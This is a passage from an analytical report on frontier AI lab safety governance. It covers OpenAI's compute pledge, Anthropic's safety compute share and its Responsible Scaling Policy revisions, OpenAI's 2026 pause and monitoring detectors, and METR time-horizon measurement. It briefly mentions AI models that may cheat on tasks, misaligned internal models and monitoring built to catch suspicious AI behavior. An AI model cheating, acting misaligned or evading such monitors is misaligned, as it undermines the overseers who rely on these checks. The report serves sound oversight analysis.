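Later in 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its promise of 20 percent of "its computing resources". OpenAI answered that it had promised at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured", over a "multi-year period". It said the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that the company continued to uphold it.

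The original announcement only partly supports this reply. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised all the compute to one team. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. It also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias, the safety of ChatGPT and other problems. If that existing work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet much of its pledge with work it was already doing.

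The pledge runs until July 2027, so a refusal of chips in 2024 doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken it. The stronger criticism is that nobody could have proved a breach at any point, because OpenAI didn't say which compute it was counting, what work qualified or how much it would provide each year.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things for labs to track: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab divides its compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

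About 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous content.

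Anthropic gave another figure of about 12 percent for the part of its AI R&D that relies on AI. The figures probably differ because of how safety researchers use chips. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a lab's large training runs can account for most of its compute even when many of its people work on safety.

The 6 percent is also a share of R&D compute alone, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending was for something other than serving paying customers. If R&D took exactly 73 percent at some lab, 6 percent of R&D would be a little over 4 percent of all compute. Gan's economic model of a lab starts with 5 percent of all compute for safety, 50 percent for capability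 research and 45 percent for customers. Safety's share of R&D in that model is 5 parts in 55, or about 9 percent, which is higher than Anthropic's 6 percent.

A single week can show roughly how large the safety share is. Anthropic is unlikely to have been devoting a third of its R&D compute to separately identified safety research in July and happened to measure a week at 6 percent. But one week can't show a trend, and it may not be typical. A lab might have 100,000 chips on R&D, with 6,000 doing safety research and 50,000 running one large training job. If the lab moves those 50,000 chips to serving customers when the job ends, its safety share rises from 6 to 12 percent, although safety research has gained no chips. A rule that used this measure would need either an average over several months or measurements from weeks picked by someone outside the lab.

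Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes. It says comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data. It also expects the numbers to change if the leading labs agree to slow down.

OpenAI's main public account of its research, published eleven days before Anthropic's, gives no comparable figure for safety's share of compute. It has sections on coding agents, experiments and the pacing of model development, but none on that share. OpenAI can evidently sort its workloads, because it traced where the compute went after it restricted work on Astra in August.

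*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed in November that all frontier labs regularly report how they use their compute. The reports might separate AI R&D, safety R&D and service to outside customers, and third-party auditors would verify them. Until labs disclose this kind of information, we can't tell whether Anthropic's 6 percent is high or low for the industry.

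### What counts as safety work

Auditors could count chips more easily than they could determine what the chips were used for. Gan points out that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

Monitoring is one difficulty in measuring safety budgets. Anthropic has a system that checks its AI agents' actions before they take effect, and it analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, IT之家 reports. This is safety spending, but its cost rises with the amount of work the agents do. A lab that doubled its use of agents might double its monitoring bill and learn nothing new about how to make the next model safe. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). That figure is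 a different quantity from the 20 percent in OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

Product safeguards raise the same problem. A classifier that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon reduces the risk from today's model, but the lab also needs it to sell that model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a disclosure that lists such classifiers separately. Capabilities R&D takes 64 percent of the lab's compute, R&D on other subjects, including safety, takes 4 percent, and classifiers take another 4 percent. Most of the rest serves customers or is idle. R&D on other subjects is therefore about 6 percent of all R&D compute. If the lab counted its classifiers as part of that R&D, it could report 11 percent.

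Research that improves both safety and capability is even harder to classify, because there is no correct answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was OpenAI's main example of an alignment technique in 2023, but it also helps turn a base model into a product that people will pay for. The Superalignment team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI now wants to build an automated AI researcher, which it argues could also do alignment research. An accountant could justify counting that project's compute as either safety or capability spending.

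The share of compute reported as safety research can easily depend more on how a lab counts work that serves both safety and capabilities than on everything else in the figure. If a tenth of the other 94 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute served both purposes, counting that tenth as safety research would raise the share from 6 percent to about 15.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, approach the boundary from the capabilities side because they want to limit the compute that labs spend on making AI more capable. They consider a perfect classification impossible, so they choose to err toward counting doubtful work as capabilities research, which leaves a lab little to gain by redescribing it. They would consider removing the exemption for narrow safety work if the line proved too hard to judge.

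Anthropic's treatment of mixed work also tends to be strict, which seems right for a required minimum. A lab that must reach a quota has an incentive to rename other projects as safety work, and a strict definition leaves it fewer projects to rename. But the lab then gets no credit for research that makes a model both safer and more useful. Some of the most valuable safety work may be like this, because a lab has commercial reasons to adopt the results.

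Even a strict definition leaves room for error when the share is small. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each lab log every workload with details such as the user, the model and the chip-hours. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent, even if labs tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a cap on capabilities research, which takes most of a lab's compute. But if the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is as large as the safety share an auditor would be trying to confirm.

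### Chips, people and money

Counting staff or money avoids some of these problems but creates others. Suppose Alder, the invented lab that spends $2 billion a year on research compute, gives 6 percent of that, or $120 million, to safety research. It also employs 1,000 researchers and engineers at a cost of $1 million each, and 150 of them work on safety. The next year it doubles its compute, uses all the new chips to train larger models and leaves the safety program unchanged.

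| Measure of Alder's safety share | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 6% | 3% |
| Research staff | 15% | 15% |
| Compute and staff spending together | 9% | 5.4% |

A press officer would quote the staff figure and a critic would quote the compute figure, and both would be accurate. But the staff figure doesn't show that capability research has twice as many chips as before while safety research has no more. It would also have looked healthy at Superalignment, where researchers complained that they lacked chips for their work. And it becomes less informative each year as AI agents take over research tasks, since a team of ten with thousands of agents can do more than a team of fifty without them.

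The compute count has the opposite bias. Some safety work, such as designing an evaluation or looking for flaws in an argument that a model is safe, takes a lot of skilled time but little compute. A lab that did this work well would look negligent if outsiders saw only its compute figures.

Money covers both compute and staff, so it is probably the best single measure of effort, but it also depends most on private information. An outsider can estimate a lab's chips from its data centers, or count the researchers who list safety work in public profiles, but only the lab knows which salaries and cloud bills it has assigned to safety. Publications are the easiest to count but the least informative about budgets. A regulator would do better to ask for compute and staff figures separately, because a gap between them, as at Alder, is a reason to ask whether the safety team has what it needs.

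### A third of the budget

The most prominent target is much higher than any of these figures. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to give "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

The one-third and Anthropic's 6 percent cover different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic needs to spend five or six times as much. Bengio and colleagues were writing about budgets, which include salaries, while Anthropic measured compute. The researchers also had a wider range of work in mind, including making models honest, making them reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, testing them for dangerous abilities, reducing bias and building defenses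 against misuse. Much of the work on reliability also makes a model more useful, so Anthropic's method would leave it out.

These differences could account for part of the gap, though probably not all of it. In its first year, Alder spends $270 million of its $3 billion on safety. A third would be $1 billion, or $730 million more. Alder could reach that target by relabeling alone only if more than a quarter of its other spending qualified as safety work. Reaching it by hiring alone would take about 1,100 more safety researchers, which would more than double its staff.

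Bengio and colleagues described a third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on AI capabilities, which holds only if a good part of the remaining two-thirds goes to something else. They didn't derive the fraction from an estimate of risk or of how much money safety research can use. Their main argument was that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and that training bigger models won't solve these problems by itself. This is a good case for spending much more than labs did in 2023, but it would support a quarter or a half about equally well.

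The one-third share also doesn't depend on what a lab says it is building or how strong its models are. For regulation, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows.

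## Safeguards triggered by capability thresholds

Several labs already have voluntary policies built on milestones like these. In an *if-then commitment*, a lab promises to take a specified safety measure if a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a defined level of a dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. These policies are the closest thing to a capability rule that labs already follow, although they specify safeguards rather than spending amounts.

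### One threshold, step by step

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has a threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. A full if-then commitment for this threshold would work as follows:

1. Anthropic defines the dangerous ability. Here it is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.
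2. It tests its models for that ability, using anything from quick checks of biological knowledge to trials in a working laboratory.
3. It compares the results with the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.
4. If a model has crossed it, Anthropic applies the required safeguards. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model.
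5. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic stops training the model or delays its release until they are.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop in this way and withdrew the promise in February 2026. The other four steps remain.

Comparing test results with the threshold has been harder than Anthropic expected. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule out the dangerous ability.

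A threshold of this kind requires a lab to achieve a result, however much it spends. Anthropic expects to be able to make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophic attacks by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. The lab can spend little if a cheap classifier is good enough, but no budget is large enough if no known safeguard works. This avoids one of the problems with measuring a safety share, because nobody has to decide whether the classifier counts as safety spending.

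But a required result doesn't by itself make a lab start work early, the way the promise to stop did. A lab that expects to lose months of training or sales if its safeguards are late has a commercial reason to fund them in advance. Anthropic calls this effect a "forcing function" and says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers.

### The pause commitment of 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without people. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the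 safety procedures".

The plan included a margin for error. Anthropic measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. It would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. If the dangerous level were 600 units, for example, a model would trigger the tests at 100. A model at 99 units would pass, but even in this nearly worst case, the next test would come at 396 units, about a third below the dangerous level.

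If a model reached the tests' threshold and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If the tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones, update the policy and resume. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

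Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which was closer to a budget commitment than most of the policy. But it didn't set aside a particular sum, and its board could amend the policy. Anthropic expected to loosen the restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

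### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the commitment to have adequate safeguards but relaxed many of the rules supporting it. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates, saying that the science of testing was too immature for a precise figure. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had concluded that the capability levels it first chose didn't call for them. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

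In a note on the same revision, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had fallen short of the old policy in a few ways. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The same version widened the emergency clause, which had been for rogue states, so that it could cover an ordinary competitor. Williams and Freund explain that under the new wording, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

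In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, by which point the 2023 text would have required it to define ASL-4 tests. That same month, it also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring security measures to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one, which may well be right.

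### What version 3.0 removed and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language and stopped listing required safeguards for levels well beyond current models. Protection against theft by state-level attackers, which had been a commitment for a later level, became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would write a case showing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

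The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering all its public models and some internal ones. If a report on a "highly capable" model omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly.

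In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. This promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, and delay until it can. Neither promise applies when several labs are close together and some have weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy.

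Anthropic mainly argued that a lab that pauses alone may fall behind less careful developers, who would then set the pace. The lab would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company probably can't meet. The research organization RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its later safety levels loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

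These reasons don't all support the same change. Ambiguous tests are a reason to redesign the thresholds, and could equally justify a stricter rule that a lab must stop whenever it can't rule out the danger. Competition is a reason to drop the pause even if the tests are perfect and the dangerous models are no safer than Anthropic thought in 2023.

### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of abandoning many of its commitments, including a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day the new version was released, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to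 similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

People had good grounds for that impression. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement in support of a British government proposal, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. A critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had said the policy was an explicit commitment they should be held to. The written policy supports Karnofsky on whether Anthropic could change it, but the critics have the stronger case about how Anthropic presented it. People deciding whether to trust or work for the company would have relied on both the written policy and Anthropic's presentation of it.

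Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first but became more positive. They argue that the escape clause had always made the old commitments conditional, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. One change they describe is that Anthropic's plans for future safeguards now start with weaker measures, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them.

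Williams and Freund also point out that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason to misread its own tests, because deciding that a model hadn't crossed a threshold could spare the company an expensive pause. If it used the escape clause instead, it would benefit from arguing that its model added little to the risk from other developers' models. They think it is better for a lab to be honest about its limits than to maintain a commitment it won't honor.

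However, they still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't have the same effect. Other labs may cite the change to justify weakening their own policies without adopting the new reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which would have combined a threshold policy with a safety budget. As written, the policy only makes a designated officer responsible for ensuring that its implementation gets "sufficient resources".

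Anthropic has met some of the roadmap goals. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reports building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers, intended to match or beat anything participants in its public reward program could find. Anthropic finished the system in October, almost three months ahead of its target date. It chose the goal and graded the result itself, as Williams and Freund had warned, but it had published the goal and the date in February.

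### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

The policy's most demanding threshold concerns AI systems that automate AI research. A lab crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, capability in a normal year grows as much as it would from a ninefold increase in effective compute. Progress has doubled in speed if a lab achieves two normal years' growth, equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase, in one year.

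Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again on July 8. The July revision covered cases where progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower still without AI tools. Anthropic decided these cases wouldn't meet the threshold, since the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The evaluator METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had reached even the revised threshold by July 15, a week later, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models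 hadn't crossed the threshold by that date.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Using a forecast gives safety staff more time, but outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

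At this threshold, Anthropic's plan calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, searches of those logs for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, and deeper tests of its models' alignment, but it doesn't call for a pause. The outside-review requirement and the conditional promises to delay apply to highly capable models. The day before the filing, Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to have crossed the threshold. A company can therefore meet the threshold because of its trend without having a model that triggers those duties.

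Soon afterward, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy left Anthropic free to pause whenever it thought best. But a discretionary pause gives less assurance than a promised one, because outsiders can't predict when the company will pause or for how long.

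The declaration also fits Williams and Freund's argument about incentives. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have triggered requirements that might have stopped development, whereas the new policy let Anthropic acknowledge crossing it without stopping. Any capability rule that relies on a lab's own assessments faces this trade-off, because harsher consequences make an honest assessment less likely.

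### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which dates from 2024, uses *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards.

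All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Progress at twice the earlier rate, or models that could replace all research staff | For Critical, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a superhuman research agent | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, or models that could automate a research team |
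| What the lab must do | Carry out its own security, logging and alignment plan | Have adequate safeguards during development | Review the safety case before release and before large-scale internal use |
| If competitors have weaker safeguards | Stronger measures remain recommendations unless Anthropic has a clear lead | May adjust its requirements | May not adopt the measures itself |

A lab whose progress had tripled in speed would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's, which requires a sustained fivefold increase. It would probably also be past Google DeepMind's, though the word "substantially" in that threshold is open to interpretation. The industry has no single threshold that a regulator could adopt.

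The three labs' policies are more alike on competition. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind recommended its measures to the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Each lab's safeguards therefore depend partly on the other labs' conduct, and if every lab used its exception, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

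A lab can define a threshold precisely and still leave itself room to judge what counts as an adequate safeguard, and so to accept a weak one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI generally didn't state how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

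### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 are a test of whether a threshold can make a lab slow down. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped all jobs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each job before letting it resume. It used a two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen security and extend its monitoring.

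OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model it was then testing. One way for a model to reach that level is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's use with tools.

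Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for the wider slowdown, along with rapid progress in its internal research. Press accounts put more weight on the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the pause followed the break-in, and Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited a source who said the break-in had started a broader change in thinking about scaling.

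The dates support that account of the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18, so if it was over by then, it had begun by August 4. OpenAI didn't reach its formal threshold finding on Astra until the night of August 6, too late to have started the pause, though early test results may have added to the concern. The finding led to the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18 while the company ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI didn't attribute that delay to either event alone.

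The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. Astra took no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models High for hacking ability, not Critical, so the models involved apparently did not require the framework's strictest controls during development. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another OpenAI model, built for long-running tasks, that failed in ways the company's existing tests missed, and the company paused internal access to it. A threshold can only trigger safeguards for dangers that have been defined in advance, and capability tests also have limits. A rule based on capability therefore also needs a way to respond to incidents.

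OpenAI's new monitoring is close to a working capability rule. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use that involves tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

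The 20 percent overhead applies only to the inference compute (used to run models, not update them) that the monitoring covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored work used 30 percent of the company's inference compute, monitoring would add 6 percent to the company's total inference compute. As more models pass the Sol level, monitoring will use more compute without anyone setting a new budget. But that compute goes to supervision, and OpenAI would still have to decide separately how much to spend on research that makes models safer.

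That month, days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both labs had threshold policies and fairly similar concerns, but they reached opposite decisions.

### Revision or retreat

If a lab chooses the threshold and the response in a capability rule, the rule is itself a promise of restraint, and the lab can rewrite it when it becomes costly. This weakens the rule's appeal, which is that it seems not to depend on what a lab says about itself. Cedar, the invented lab with modest aims and strong models, owed $500 million because its 16-hour model was above an eight-hour threshold. If Cedar also wrote the rule, it could raise the threshold to 20 hours and owe $100 million, without hiding anything from the testers.

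The reply is that a lab should revise its rules as it learns. Nobody in 2023 could have specified the right tests for the models of 2026, and a lab can't correct mistakes in rules it isn't allowed to change. Anthropic decided that early signs of autonomy didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, which may have saved money for addressing more serious dangers. Williams and Freund likewise think that current frameworks won't remain suitable and that the industry shouldn't settle on one too soon.

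The best way to tell which kind of change a lab has made is to look at its reason. New evidence that an ability is less dangerous, or that a cheaper safeguard works equally well, justifies a weaker requirement. Finding that a safeguard is expensive doesn't, because the danger is the same. Anthropic accepts something like this distinction for its roadmap, where it says it will try not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Much of the February 2026 rewrite does poorly by that standard. Anthropic moved the hardest security requirements out of its commitments largely because it didn't expect to be able to meet them alone.

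It would answer that competition changes the consequences of a pause as well as its cost, because a pause that gives a careless rival the lead could increase the total risk. This is a legitimate argument about safety, but it depends on a prediction about rivals that is hard to check, and any lab near the front can make the argument at any time. To count as evidence, the argument would need specifics, such as which competitor would take the lead, how soon, and with what safeguards.

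A threshold revision made just before a model crosses the threshold deserves more suspicion than one made long before any model approaches it, even if the reasoning is sound, because a lab that revises early can't know whether the change will help or hurt its plans. The July 2026 change to Anthropic's automation threshold came a week before the date on which METR thinks the company may have crossed it. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by assessing its current models under both the old and new definitions and publishing both results.

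The overall direction of the changes is also informative, since honest corrections should sometimes make a rule stricter. Anthropic's record is mixed. It has added thresholds and regular reports, and in April 2026 it gave its independent oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. Most of the rules it has removed or loosened limited when it may train and release models. This comparison is possible because Anthropic keeps a public log of every version with its reasons.

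OpenAI now faces the same questions. In August, it said it would revise its Preparedness Framework because its approach had to extend beyond the current one. At the time, it had a model that it couldn't place below Critical. Pachocki wants such frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce. Until that happens, OpenAI can decide for itself whether the next version still requires adequate safeguards while it develops a Critical model.

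## Capability measures available to outsiders

A lab has less room to reinterpret a threshold if someone else measures its models' capabilities. Outsiders mostly rely on METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates of the computing power used to train a model. The first two measure what models can do. Training compute is only an input, but lawmakers use it as a proxy for capability because they can apply it before a model exists.

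### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. The first version of the test, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had 170 tasks.

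An AI model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools. The tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and human reviewers look at runs in which the model may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to the known task lengths and results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50 percent.

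Suppose the best fit for a model is a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.7. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

Someone who needed the model to succeed four times out of five would get a horizon of two hours from the same data.

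METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of human labor that a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate. People often take it to be how long an AI system can work on its own, but models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

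A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of solving a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR gave it tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The results of November 2026

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The sloping formula described earlier set the required safety share at 5 percent for a one-hour horizon and added two percentage points for each doubling. Under that formula,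 the share would have risen from 5 percent to about 14.5 percent in 20 months.

Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. They are weaker on work that depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so developers have found it easier to improve models at mathematics and coding than at choosing a research direction. Even so, METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

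These capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", according to the title of the November report. To locate a model's 50 percent point, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, and it has been running out of tasks that models fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

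That interval would make a large difference to what a lab owes under a budget rule. A lab that spends $2 billion a year on research compute would owe $193 million at 5 hours under the sloping formula and $342 million at 66 hours. With a step at eight hours, it would owe either $100 million or $500 million, and the test result wouldn't be precise enough to determine which.

The problem was no easier for unreleased models. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on its ability. METR judged from other evidence that the model was roughly on trend.

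Making harder tasks is slow. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Three attempts at each of fifty such tasks would cost about $1.2 million, which is small next to a frontier lab's budget. Finding the people is harder than paying them because, as Lee points out, many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Each attempt would also take four weeks, during which the leading time horizon grows by about a fifth.

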